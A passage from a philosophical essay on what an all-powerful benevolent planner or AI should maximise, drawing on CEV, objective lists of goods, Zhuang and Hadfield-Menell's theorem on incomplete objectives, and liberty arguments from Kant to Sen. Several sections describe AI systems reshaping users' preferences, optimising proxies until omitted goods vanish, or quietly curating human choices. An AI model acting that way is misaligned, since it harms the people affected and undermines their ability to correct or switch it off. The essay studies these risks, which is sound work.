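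These conditions deal with ordinary mistakes, but they work less well against a planner that changes people, because the changes need not involve false beliefs. Parfit's addict knows exactly what the drug does and still wants it every morning. Someone who has been rewired to want only to lie on the ground could learn all about neurosurgery and still want only that. To exclude these wishes, the planner must ask what people would want if nobody had tampered with them, and then decide which influences count as tampering, since parents, teachers and advertisers all shape what people want.

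Being fully informed may also be impossible. David Sobel, an American philosopher, pointed out in 1994 that part of living some lives is not knowing about the alternatives. A person who remembers all the other lives she might lead cannot also know what it is like to grow up in an Amish community without ever having considered another life. Information can also change people's desires in ways that have no bearing on what is good for them. A vivid film about digestion might permanently put someone off dinner parties, but that would not show that dinner parties had never been good for her.

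Harsanyi went further and excluded wishes that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however well informed they are. Most people will welcome this. But a sadist's wish may involve no mistake, so excluding it requires a moral judgement that the planner has to get from somewhere else.

### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) makes the most ambitious proposal of this kind. A very powerful machine would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on those wishes. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would not help him. If Fred wanted to kill Steve out of hatred, but hoped to become someone who did not hate, the machine would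 leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes.

Yudkowsky intended this as an alternative to giving a machine a short list of moral principles. He cites *With Folded Hands* as an example of what happens when the list includes safety but omits liberty. The machine would examine human minds as they are, so it would take into account love, freedom, mischief and anything else people care about, even if its designers had forgotten to mention them. It would also have less reason to change our wishes into ones that are easier to grant, since it would first work out whether we would want it to change us.

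When extrapolated wishes conflict, Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and settled they are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we could not understand, the machine might stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill our lives with them. Where our wishes did not converge, it would leave options open, and if they were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should shut down safely. Yudkowsky revised part of this proposal before publishing it because he had come to worry that if the first version of the machine required compromise on everything, nobody could ever agree to improve its rules.

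Before anyone can work out what we would want if we were wiser, somebody also has to decide what counts as knowing more or growing up together. At first that would be the programmers, and Yudkowsky admits that their starting point could make an enormous difference. He hopes that a decent first version of the procedure could obtain a better one from humanity, but different starting points might lead to different answers, each acceptable by its own standards.

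The proposal also doesn't guarantee anyone's rights. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would still be selfish after extrapolation, and would vote to exclude the other 20 per cent or to let people create innocent beings and torture them. He refuses to include a bill of rights because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. That is a fair reason to be modest about a long list, but a weaker reason to leave out a ban on torture, since we can be much more confident in that ban than in any prediction of what billions of improved people would vote for.

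If people's extrapolated selves did not want the machine to act on extrapolated wishes, it would replace itself or shut down, but living people who disagreed would not have the same power. Yudkowsky says that they would have no obligation to change their minds, because the machine has no moral authority, but it would act anyway. He suggests that a "Last Judge" might review the outcome beforehand and approve or veto it. The judge's horror would be hard to interpret, because many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by some of the things that had improved.

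Suppose the Last Judge sees the drugged town. If she approves it because improved people would choose it, the unacceptable-world objection applies to this definition too. If she rejects it, she is relying on her own view of what is good. Yudkowsky recognizes this difficulty and writes that anyone who adjusts the process to get the answer they think is right might as well abandon the process. But he would allow the programmers to reject an outcome and start again, perhaps twice.

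### Preferences as an aim for AI systems

Developers of AI systems already meet some of these problems, because they often train assistants to give the answers that people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that this is the wrong target, because preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values and people may be unable to rank some values on a single scale. It proposes that assistants follow standards suited to their role, negotiated by the people they affect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) similarly argues that assistants should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles that come from fair deliberation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman et al., 2025) extends the criticism to institutions and calls for models that can distinguish lasting values from passing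 preferences. Standards for a role are easier to find for a tutor or a travel agent than for a planner in charge of everything.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues showed mathematically that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing what its users want. They compared eight aims that allow for changing preferences, including serving the preferences people had at the start. Each one either risked influence that users would not want or made the system too cautious.

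## Would a list of several goods do better?

A planner that grants wishes still needs a standard for which wishes count. It might do better to state that standard openly, as a list of things that are good for people. The drugged town has plenty of happiness but little knowledge or achievement, and people in the guarded town have long lives but little else of value. A planner that valued all of these goods would seem to have a reason not to build either town.

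### Two lists and where they came from

John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher, names seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980): life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion and practical reasonableness, which means ordering one's own life sensibly. Pleasure is not on the list, and Finnis uses the experience machine to argue that pleasure is not what makes the other goods worth having.

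Finnis thinks that anyone who reflects on their own reasons can see that these goods are worth having, and he does not try to derive the list from facts about human nature. For example, "I wanted to know" explains why someone opened a book, even if they don't say what the knowledge was for. He also argues that people who seriously deny that knowledge is good presumably think their denial is a truth worth knowing. But that shows at most that people who make arguments value some truths, perhaps only as a means to something else. The appeal to reflection also leaves disagreements unsettled, such as whether religion is good, since many thoughtful people see no value in it.

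Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* lists ten capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something. The list covers a life of normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason, belonging with others, relations with other species, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. Nussbaum asked what a life worthy of human dignity requires, drawing on Aristotle and Marx. She revised the list after years of discussion, including with women's groups in India. Amartya Sen, who developed the idea of capabilities, declined to fix a list because he wanted each society to settle the matter by public debate.

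Nussbaum's list sets out what a government owes every citizen. She does not offer it as a complete account of living well, because she wants people of different religions and philosophies to be able to accept it as a basis for a constitution. A planner looking for the best world needs more than this list, because it must also compare worlds in which everybody already has what they are owed.

### Enjoying what is good

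The hermit who wants no friends and would not enjoy them is a problem for any list of goods that includes friendship. To deal with such cases, Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* that what is good for people might be to have knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things. Hedonists and their opponents would then each be partly right. Pleasure in the wrong things would have no value, and neither would knowledge or love that gave no pleasure.

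On this view, friends would do the hermit no good unless he came to want them, and Smart's man gains nothing from his evenings at the electrodes. But the view implies that a baby gains nothing from a warm bath, which is hard to believe. A milder version would give some value to pleasure alone and to joyless knowledge, and much more to the two together, but the planner would then have to know how much more.

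### Adding or multiplying

Any planner with a list of goods needs a rule for combining them. Suppose there are five goods, each scored from 0 to 1.

| | All five goods at 0.8 | Four at 0.8 and one at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0 |

If the planner averages its scores for the five goods, losing one good entirely lowers the result by at most a fifth of the maximum, so the planner will accept that loss for a large enough gain in the others. Multiplying the scores rules out this trade, because a world that lacks any one of the goods scores zero, however much it has of the rest.

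A planner that adds up the goods on a list may produce only one of them, which people who make lists seldom intend. Suppose that the list has five goods, none with an upper limit, and that the planner has 100 units of resources, each of which produces one unit of any good. The planner then discovers a drug that produces ten units of happiness per unit of resources. If it divides its resources equally among the goods, it gets 200 units of happiness and 20 of each other good, for a total of 280. If it puts everything into the drug, it gets 1,000. An adding planner therefore builds the drugged town, even though happiness is only one of the five goods.

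A multiplying planner spends 20 units on each good both before and after the discovery, because an equal division of spending gives the highest product whatever the prices. Moving 2 of the 20 units from one good to another would multiply the first good by 0.9 and the second by 1.1, and so the product by 0.99. A planner that adds the square roots of the goods takes a middle course. It would spend about 71 of its 100 units on the drug and about 7 on each of the other goods.

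The United Nations has faced a small version of this choice with its Human Development Index, which combines scores for health, education and income. For twenty years the index was the average of the three scores. Since 2010 it has been the cube root of their product, so a country can no longer fully make up for poor schooling with high income.

Multiplying gives badly wrong results when we apply it to a single life. A woman with no interest in art would have a life worth nothing, however much she loved her family and her work. When we apply it to whole worlds, the planner oddly has no reason to provide any of the other goods once one has gone for ever. If nobody in the town could play again, the planner would have no reason to feed anyone.

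Finnis avoids the choice by denying that the basic goods have a common measure. None ranks above the others, and no amount of one equals an amount of another. Without totals, there is no highest-scoring world for critics to object to. But the planner can then call one world better than another only if it has at least as much of every good and more of some. The planner can't even rank the ordinary town above one with slightly more play and far less knowledge.

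### Leaving one thing off

However the planner combines the goods on its list, it will ignore any that were left off. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that leaving out a single value could ruin the whole future. He imagines minds that share nearly all human values. One lacks only boredom, so it replays its best experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries, found a perfect lover and helped a friend without having done any of these things. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether this last mind is possible.

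He would welcome a future of strange beings with pleasures and aims he could not understand, but he thinks it will come about only if something that values it works to produce it. He also allows that some values could be lost without disaster. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three whose loss would do the most damage.

This argument depends on the claims that a powerful planner will drive whatever it does not value down to nothing, and that a world with none of some particular good is close to worthless. The second claim is very plausible for consciousness, but that may be because love, enjoyment and the appreciation of beauty all require it. It is less plausible for boredom, because a world in which conscious friends happily relive one splendid day seems much worse than it could be, but not worthless.

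### A theorem about incomplete lists

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides a mathematical counterpart to the claim about what happens to omitted goods. It models a human who gives instructions to a robot, but the mathematics does not require the planner to be a machine.

A state of the world, s, consists of L numbers, one for each thing the human cares about. Her utility, U(s), rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with each number. Raising one number therefore leaves less room for the others. Each number also has a minimum. The robot receives a score that rises with only J of the numbers, where J < L, and it keeps improving that score until it is as close as possible to the highest attainable value.

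If the world settles into a final state, every good missing from the robot's list ends up at its floor. If an unlisted good were still above its floor, the robot could get a higher score by taking a little of it away and using the resources to increase a listed good, so the world would not yet have reached its final state.

That alone does not show that the final state is bad. The main theorem gives the exact conditions under which it is. Suppose that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states that give the human at least u is compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then for any incomplete list and any u, the robot will leave the human with no more than u, provided that the floor of an omitted good is low enough. Conversely, if the sets are not all compact, a robot could pursue some incomplete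 list to the limit while utility kept returning to a tolerable level.

The loss is unavoidable. Compactness guarantees that, among the states the human finds acceptable, one scores highest on the robot's list. From there, the robot can still lower an omitted good a little further and raise a listed one. The resulting state scores higher than every acceptable one, so it must be unacceptable, and a robot that keeps improving its score must eventually leave the acceptable states.

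The conditions hold in many ordinary cases. They hold, for example, when utility and cost are each sums of separate terms, the ratio of benefit to cost for each further unit of a good falls steadily towards zero, and the cost of a further unit never becomes negligible. Since utility is a sum in this example, a human whose utility adds the values of different goods is no safer than one whose utility multiplies them.

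Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the process with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's score includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with all four at 5. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the total is only 14.1. The early results would therefore look good, even though the total ends up lower than it began.

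The harm from omitting a good depends on how far that good can fall. In the example nothing falls below zero, so the loss is moderate. A planner that leaves beauty off its list may produce an ugly town, but if it leaves out freedom from pain, there may be hardly any limit to how bad things get. The theorem also assumes that every good competes with every other for resources. If friendship makes people healthier, a planner that values only health will keep some friendship until it finds a way to keep people well that uses fewer resources.

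One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to forbid the robot to change anything that is not on its list. If the listed goods are scored suitably, any increase in the score is then a real improvement. But somebody has to make sure that a large and partly unknown set of things stays the same, and a planner that managed this would also preserve whatever was wrong with them.

The other remedy is to let the human revise the list at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This helps only if the robot does not waste resources, since a robot that could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain would have to be off from the start. If the robot is efficient, the human should list the goods that currently bring her the most utility for the resources they use. A higher score then always means higher utility as long as the changes are small enough, and she stops the robot or gives it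 a new list before they become large. She can also combine both remedies by listing the most and least valuable goods at each step while the robot holds everything else fixed. This process leads to the best possible state, given standard assumptions about diminishing returns.

A list need not be complete, then, if people can keep correcting it. But the planner must not change the world faster than people can react, or make it harder for them to change its instructions. People must also notice what has gone missing, and those in Underhill's town stop noticing once the humanoids have operated on them.

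### Being made to flourish

Even a complete list of goods with the right weights leads to a world that many people would dislike. The planner might wake every resident at seven for two hours of astronomy, send them after lunch to meet friends it has chosen for them, and have them work on difficult projects in the evening. Anyone who would rather watch television could not, because television is not on the list.

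A competent planner would not run the town quite like that, because force undermines several of the goods. People who are ordered to meet may never become friends, and nobody exercises practical reasonableness by obeying a timetable. On Parfit's suggestion, astronomy also doesn't benefit residents who hate it. The planner would do better to change what residents want. It could seat likely friends together, let the television break down, and give everyone a drug that makes astronomy fascinating.

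The result would be a town of keen astronomers with close friends, which is far more attractive than the drugged town. The main remaining objection is to how the residents came to be this way. If they had developed these interests on their own, few people would find anything wrong with the town, except perhaps that it leaves no time for idleness.

Nussbaum's capabilities are meant to avoid the compulsion. A government that aims at capabilities provides libraries, free time and safe streets and lets adults decide what to do with them. A person who is fasting and one who is starving may eat equally little, but only the one who is fasting has the capability to eat well. Unlike a planner that counts wishes, such a government would also have a reason to help the malnourished women of Andhra Pradesh before they complained.

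A planner that maximised capabilities would still have reasons to interfere. A dead climber has no opportunities, and a person who enters an experience machine for life gives up nearly all of hers. To maximise people's opportunities over their whole lives, the planner would have to stop them from using their freedom in ways that would reduce it later. It could end up locking doors and taking away knives, as the robots do in *With Folded Hands*. Nussbaum requires schooling for children, and accepts some regulation of adults' health and safety because other capabilities depend on them. She limits the danger by asking only for an adequate level of each capability, not the highest.

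Opportunities may also be the wrong measure of how good a world is. Suppose everyone in a town has excellent libraries and plenty of free time, but they all freely choose to stay at home alone. The town gets the same capabilities score as one full of readers and friends. That seems right as a judgement of its government, which has done its job, but wrong as a judgement of how well its people's lives are going.

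### No easy eutopia

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether a future that had almost everything would be nearly as good as the best possible one. Their "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others and can choose among many cultures and groups. Science keeps advancing, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

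They measure how good a future is by comparing it with gambles. A future has half the value of the best one if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best one or extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least that good. Their claim that common-sense utopia is not mostly great therefore implies that a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better. They admit that this is unintuitive. In a note, they add that a person may hope for such a gamble and still think it wrong to choose it, because it imposes a huge risk on others.

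Their case against common-sense utopia rests largely on flaws that its inhabitants might never notice. Its population might be far too small, which could go unnoticed because nobody misses people who were never born. It might ban some of the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might treat conscious digital minds as property, or give them votes and so allow a fast-growing digital majority to abandon whatever is distinctively valuable about human life. Many people in most past societies accepted terrible wrongs, such as slavery, so it would be surprising if ours were the first society to recognize all of its own.

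One of these possible flaws is in the planner's definition of the good, and a future society risks a large loss whether it follows hedonism or an objective list. Suppose it fills the available space with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. If an objective list is correct, the society has lost almost everything of value. Suppose instead that it fills the space with people who strive, learn and love one another. If hedonism is correct, it has wasted resources that could have supported far more bliss.

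A planner unsure which of two theories is right could divide its resources equally between them and get about half of the possible value on either theory, if value rises in proportion to resources. But five independent disputes with two possible answers each produce 32 combinations, and an equal division would give each combination only a thirty-second of the resources.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use multiplication to explain how one flaw could make a future lose so much of its value. Suppose that a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. A future that does better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one that does better than 999 in 1,000 scores about 0.48. Fewer than 2 futures in 100 reach even half of that. In another of their examples,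 five factors are between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth is 0.03. The six factors average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

They support the model by pointing out that someone in severe chronic pain may have a life much closer to the average than to the best, even if everything else is going well. But that would also be true if pain simply subtracted a lot from a life's value. The numbers follow from the assumption that value is a product, and are little evidence for it. If value were instead the average of the same five factors, a typical future would score about 0.5.

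The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one of these questions right may well get the others right. If all five factors always had the same value, the product would average one-sixth, more than five times the average for independent factors, even though no single factor had improved. Critics have also pointed out that a product of positive numbers can never be negative, although a future full of suffering could be worse than no future.

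Another objection is that if value depends on very many factors, there is little point in improving one of them, because the others will still be wrong. On this view, we should care most about futures in which people would get things right if nothing disrupted them. The objection is strong if there are a hundred factors, but if there are five, quite possibly only one remains to be fixed. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* doubted that the answers matter yet, since people would need to make AI safe and put it in good hands whatever the best future is. The author replied that they do matter, but it is still unclear how much anyone can do about them.

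### Improving the ship

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for a near-perfect future to sailing for a small island. Some of their readers think of society as a ship already passing through better and worse waters, and would rather improve the ship than aim for an island it will probably miss. *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in Forethought's series, gives this objection some support. It describes partial agreement about ethics, followed by trade between people with different values, as the most likely route to a mostly great future, but only under the right conditions. If society probably won't reach a near-perfect future, improving it is still worthwhile.

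The two approaches often recommend the same things, such as keeping any small group from taking control of everything. They conflict when the nearest improvement would move a society away from the ideal. Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, argued in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that reformers may then have to give up improvements they can be fairly sure of for an ideal they understand poorly. We tend to know less about a society the less it resembles our own, so the case for taking the nearer improvement is usually strong.

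This argument works well for people who know little and can do little. A planner that could see every possible society clearly and move to any of them at once would not need to take small steps. But the planner also depends on having the right list, and whoever wrote it could not see every possible society clearly. Small steps would give people a chance to find out what they had left off the list.

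### Aiming for enough

The planner might instead try to give everyone enough of each good and then stop. Suppose enough means a happiness of at least 6.5, a life of 80 years, and some fixed amount of knowledge, friendship and freedom. Nobody would then have to study astronomy after reaching the required amount of knowledge. The ordinary town could meet this standard as it is. The guarded town falls short on happiness and freedom, and the drugged town may fall short on everything except happiness and length of life.

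The planner's choices now depend mostly on where the thresholds are set. If the threshold for happiness were 9, the ordinary town would fail and the planner would consider the drug again. The planner may also be unable to bring some people up to a threshold. It could devote all its resources to raising them slightly, or give up on them and help people just below the threshold, which Bhutan's index would reward.

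A planner may keep working even after it reaches the thresholds. Bostrom makes this point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about a machine that has to make a million paper clips. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has some reason to check again or make a few more. A planner that maximised the probability that everyone had enough would likewise keep building walls and stockpiles against ever smaller dangers. To prevent this, its instructions would also have to specify how much certainty is enough.

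The claim that nothing above the thresholds matters also seems implausible. If everyone already has enough, and the planner can cure a harmless but annoying headache without giving up anything else, the world with the cure is surely better. A defender of thresholds could say that goods above them still count, but less and less, up to some limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill examine views on which humanity could come close to such a limit, and find problems with those too.

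If good things and bad things have separate limits, a civilisation spread across all the stars it could reach would come close to the limit on good things. But if even one part in 10²² of its resources went to bad ends, it would contain about a solar system's worth of misery, enough to keep it from being mostly great. If the limit instead applies only after we subtract the bad from the good, a million galaxies of misery and a million of joy cancel out. Adding one happy solar system would then turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one.

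Neither result is an objection to an ordinary government that tries to give each citizen enough food, schooling and freedom, because it is not ranking galaxies. Such a government can also admit that more would be better. It holds that its duty ends once people have enough, and leaves them to pursue the rest themselves.

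## Is the fault in the definition or in having a planner?

A government that gives its citizens enough and then leaves them alone limits its power as well as its aims. Perhaps people dislike the drugged and guarded towns because a planner has used its power to arrange the residents' lives. To separate this objection from an objection to the life itself, suppose that the mood-lifting drug occurs naturally in the invented town's spring and the residents have drunk it for centuries. People who think this town is as bad as the drugged one object to the life its residents lead, while those who mind it much less object mainly to the planner. Many people will probably object partly to each.

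Philosophers have given several explanations of what such a planner does wrong, and a capable enough planner can answer some of them better than others.

### Kant and the fatherly ruler

Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), imagined a government that treats its people as a kind father treats his children. They have to wait for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness makes him want them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism", because it leaves the subjects with no rights. He thought the law should restrict each person's freedom only so that it fits with everyone else's under a general rule, and that people may otherwise seek happiness in their own way. According to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, he also used the word for a state in which the same person makes the laws and carries them out, so the planner is a despot in both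 senses.

One of Kant's reasons is that people disagree about what happiness is and keep changing their minds, so nobody can base a general law on it. This counts against giving everyone the same drug, but a planner that knew each resident well could give the monk his identical days and the adventurer her upheavals. Kant's other reason still applies to that planner, because its subjects remain passive and keep what they have only as long as it chooses. He wrote that people can be content with a low position if it results from their own failings or bad luck, but not if someone else's irresistible will keeps them there. That is one difference between the town with the natural spring and the town with the planner.

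Kant's own state would not satisfy many people today. He denied the vote to women, servants and labourers, and told subjects to obey even laws that they expected to make them unhappy. He also counted a law as just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, whether or not they would if asked, so a planner might claim that the drug meets this standard. Kant held that nobody can give up all their rights by contract, but the planner could leave everyone's legal rights intact and rely on the drug to stop them from wanting to use them.

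### Mill's rule against force

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant", though others may reason with, persuade or beg him. The planner therefore may not drug the water or take away Aurora's stove, but it may tell everyone how pleasant the drug is. Later in the book, Mill denies that his rule is an excuse for indifference and says that people should do far more for one another's good.

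As a utilitarian, Mill had to use results to justify his ban on forcing people for their own good. He argued that people usually understand their own interests best, and that when the public interferes in someone's private life, it will probably do so wrongly. Neither point applies to a planner that knows what is good for people. People also need practice in choosing, but a planner could leave them enough choices for that and make the rest itself. Mill's reasons therefore don't justify a complete ban, at least when the planner is this capable.

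He allowed an exception that a guardian might find useful. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by may warn him but not stop him. On this view, the humanoids could warn Aurora once that stoves burn people, but would then have to let her cook.

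The rule still lets the planner restrict a great deal, because most activities put someone else at slight risk. Underhill's car could hit a pedestrian, a fire on Aurora's stove could spread to the neighbours, and a singer could give the whole choir influenza. If every small risk to others counts as harm, the planner can rebuild most of the enclosure without breaking Mill's rule. To prevent this, someone must decide which risks are worth accepting for the sake of driving, cooking and singing.

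### Perpetual childhood

After visiting the United States in the 1830s, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville worried about a gentler kind of despotism. In *Democracy in America*, he describes a power that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It provides people's pleasures, foresees their needs and manages their work. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, this government tries to keep them children. It seldom forces them to do anything, but surrounds them with so many small rules that they gradually stop trying to do things for themselves.

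Tocqueville did not think elections would solve this. People would stop being dependent just long enough to choose a master, and then become dependent again. He thought this was much better than having a master who answered to nobody. But he also thought freedom in small daily matters was more important than freedom in great ones, because obeying all day would wear people down until they could no longer choose their rulers well.

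Tocqueville's complaint is partly a prediction about people's abilities, so a planner could try to prove it wrong by giving residents practice, as the Stockholm clubs did when their leaders arranged to be called away. But the clubs' members were preparing for lives without supervision, and the planner would never stop supervising the residents. Tocqueville also predicted that an elected government of this kind would not last, because a servile people would choose bad rulers, but that problem would not arise for an unelected planner.

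He suggested dividing power among local bodies, private associations, independent courts and a free press. He also valued legal formalities, which people find tiresome, because they slow a government down and give everyone else time to react. These are good safeguards against an ordinary government, but if a planner could overrule any court or close any newspaper, people would have them only as long as it allowed.

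### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit says that a slave is not free even if his master is kind and never interferes with him. The master could interfere at any time, so the slave does everything by permission and has good reason to keep the master in a good mood. The slave would count as free if freedom were simply the absence of interference. Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, including power that its holder never uses.

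On Pettit's view, something is wrong even with a planner that leaves the invented town exactly as it is. The residents are as happy and live as long as they did before, but the planner could drug them at any time.

The planner might answer that its power is not arbitrary. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to follow the interests and ideas of those affected. A machine that had to follow them might therefore not count as a master. Pettit later asked whether the people subject to a power control it. That seems a better test, since a machine fails it if it serves people only because its builders made it that way, as Sledge did with the humanoids.

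Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, applies a similar idea to artificial intelligence. He imagines a machine that acts in humanity's best interests and still places everyone under something like a conservatorship, where a guardian decides for an adult who cannot decide well. People would hand over their decisions one by one because the machine decides better, and would gradually lose the skill of making them. Krook compares these people to the "happy slaves" whom slaveholders in the American South described. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that nobody can be truly happy without freedom.

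Douglass was good evidence that the slaveholders were wrong about the facts, but his remark does not rule out contented servitude, which the humanoids produce by surgery. Pettit's argument against slavery is stronger because it would hold even if the slaveholders had been telling the truth.

The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold ask whether people would want to live under machines that were ethically better than themselves. They suggest that the machines might limit people's choices so skilfully that nobody noticed, and call this life in "a well-curated moral zoo". They admit that losing the freedom to behave badly is often progress, as when countries banned slavery and child labour in factories. But citizens can argue about a law against child labour and vote to change it, which is harder to do with a limit they have not noticed.

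### Can the planner count freedom?

The planner could add freedom to the goods it maximises. Every ban would then lower the planner's score, so it would need a good reason for each one. But it could still take freedom from some people to give more to others.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines a mob that will rampage through part of a town unless somebody punishes an innocent man for a crime that has enraged it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the punishment is ten years in prison and that the riot would force 500 people to hide in their homes for a month. They would lose about 42 years of freedom in total, so a planner that maximises freedom would imprison the innocent man. A planner forbidden to imprison innocent people would have to find another way to deal with the mob.

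An obvious objection to this is that if losing freedom is so bad, the planner should prefer less of the loss to more. Nozick answers that a society consists only of separate people, unlike a single person who can give up something in one part of life to gain more in another. The prisoner gets nothing in return for his ten years. This answer is convincing when the totals are fairly close, but less so if the riot would kill thousands. Nozick left open whether people may break a constraint to prevent a catastrophe.

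The planner could also count its own interference as worse than anyone else's. If it multiplied the prisoner's loss by five, to 50 years, it would refuse to imprison him to spare 500 people but would imprison him to spare 700, who would otherwise lose about 58 years in total. Giving absolute priority to avoiding its own interference would not reproduce the constraint either, because the planner would then imprison one innocent person today to avoid having to imprison two tomorrow.

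Pettit also thinks that the state should treat freedom as an aim. He argues that it would have to give people secure rights, because anyone officials may seize at will is already unfree. This is a good answer for a state that its citizens control. If nobody controls the planner, its own power would be the largest obstacle to the freedom it was trying to promote. It might have to give up that power, unless someone worse would take over.

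### The hidden puppet master

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky responds to Greg Stock, a futurist who expected pills to give people the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky would never take one, even if it was more fun than science, because he values the discovery as well as the joy. He also values freedom, and judges a future partly by whether people reached it by their own efforts. He thinks "an external puppet master" could make an otherwise identical outcome worse, even if nobody ever found out.

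If Yudkowsky is right, a planner cannot produce the best world by secretly arranging it, because the secret arranging itself makes the world worse. But freedom is only one of several values on his list, so the others can outweigh it. Suppose that a town would score 80 if left alone and 95 with secret help, before any penalty for meddling. If the planner subtracts 10 points for meddling, the town scores 85 and the planner still meddles, but if it subtracts 20, the town scores 75 and the planner leaves it alone. Yudkowsky has therefore improved the definition of the good without setting a limit on what the planner may do.

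It is also unclear what the puppet master takes away. Suppose a woman's bakery succeeds because the planner quietly steered customers to it. Like a chess player whose wins the planner has arranged, she is missing an achievement, and a list that included achievement would already include that loss. Now suppose the planner was ready to steer customers but never had to, because they liked the bread. She succeeded by her own efforts, so Yudkowsky has no complaint on that score, but Pettit would still object that the planner had the power to decide whether she succeeded.

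Very little seems wrong with the second baker's life taken by itself. The loss is easier to see if everyone in town is in her position. Parents, advertisers and luck all shape people's lives too, but none of them can guarantee the result. In this town, nothing the planner dislikes can happen, so the town's future is the planner's choice even if the planner never acts.

### The prude and the lewd

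Treating personal choice as a right that the planner must always respect causes a different problem. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) begins with the idea that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white. He then shows that even a very small sphere of personal choice can conflict with what everybody prefers.

His example involves two people, whom he calls Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* that at most one of them will read.

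| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's explanation of these rankings. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude would rather nobody read it, but thinks it will do less damage in his own hands than in Lewd's.

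Suppose each person decides about his own reading. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude decides, and he prefers that nobody read it, so nobody reading it is better. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, and he prefers to read it, so Lewd reading it is better. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. Each of the three options is therefore worse than one of the others, and the planner has no best option.

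Sen proved that this can happen under any rule for choosing that meets three conditions, so no such rule can always find a best option. The rule must work whatever people's preferences are, rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, and give each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options.

Some critics answered that society needs to protect a choice only when nobody else objects to it. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, pointed out that this kind of liberalism requires only respect for unanimous preferences. It would not protect a person's choice of pink walls if a single neighbour disapproved.

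A better answer is that the two men can make a deal. Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd agrees not to, and nobody has forced either of them, which helps to explain why Crooked Timber finds strictly no inconsistency with liberalism. Sen later objected that somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading, which would itself be a serious intrusion. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (List, 2004) argues that freedom in Pettit's sense runs into a version of the same paradox, and that restricting the preferences people may have is not an easy way out. The second claim seems right, because people are hardly free in Pettit's sense if they would lose their freedom as soon as their neighbours became nosier.

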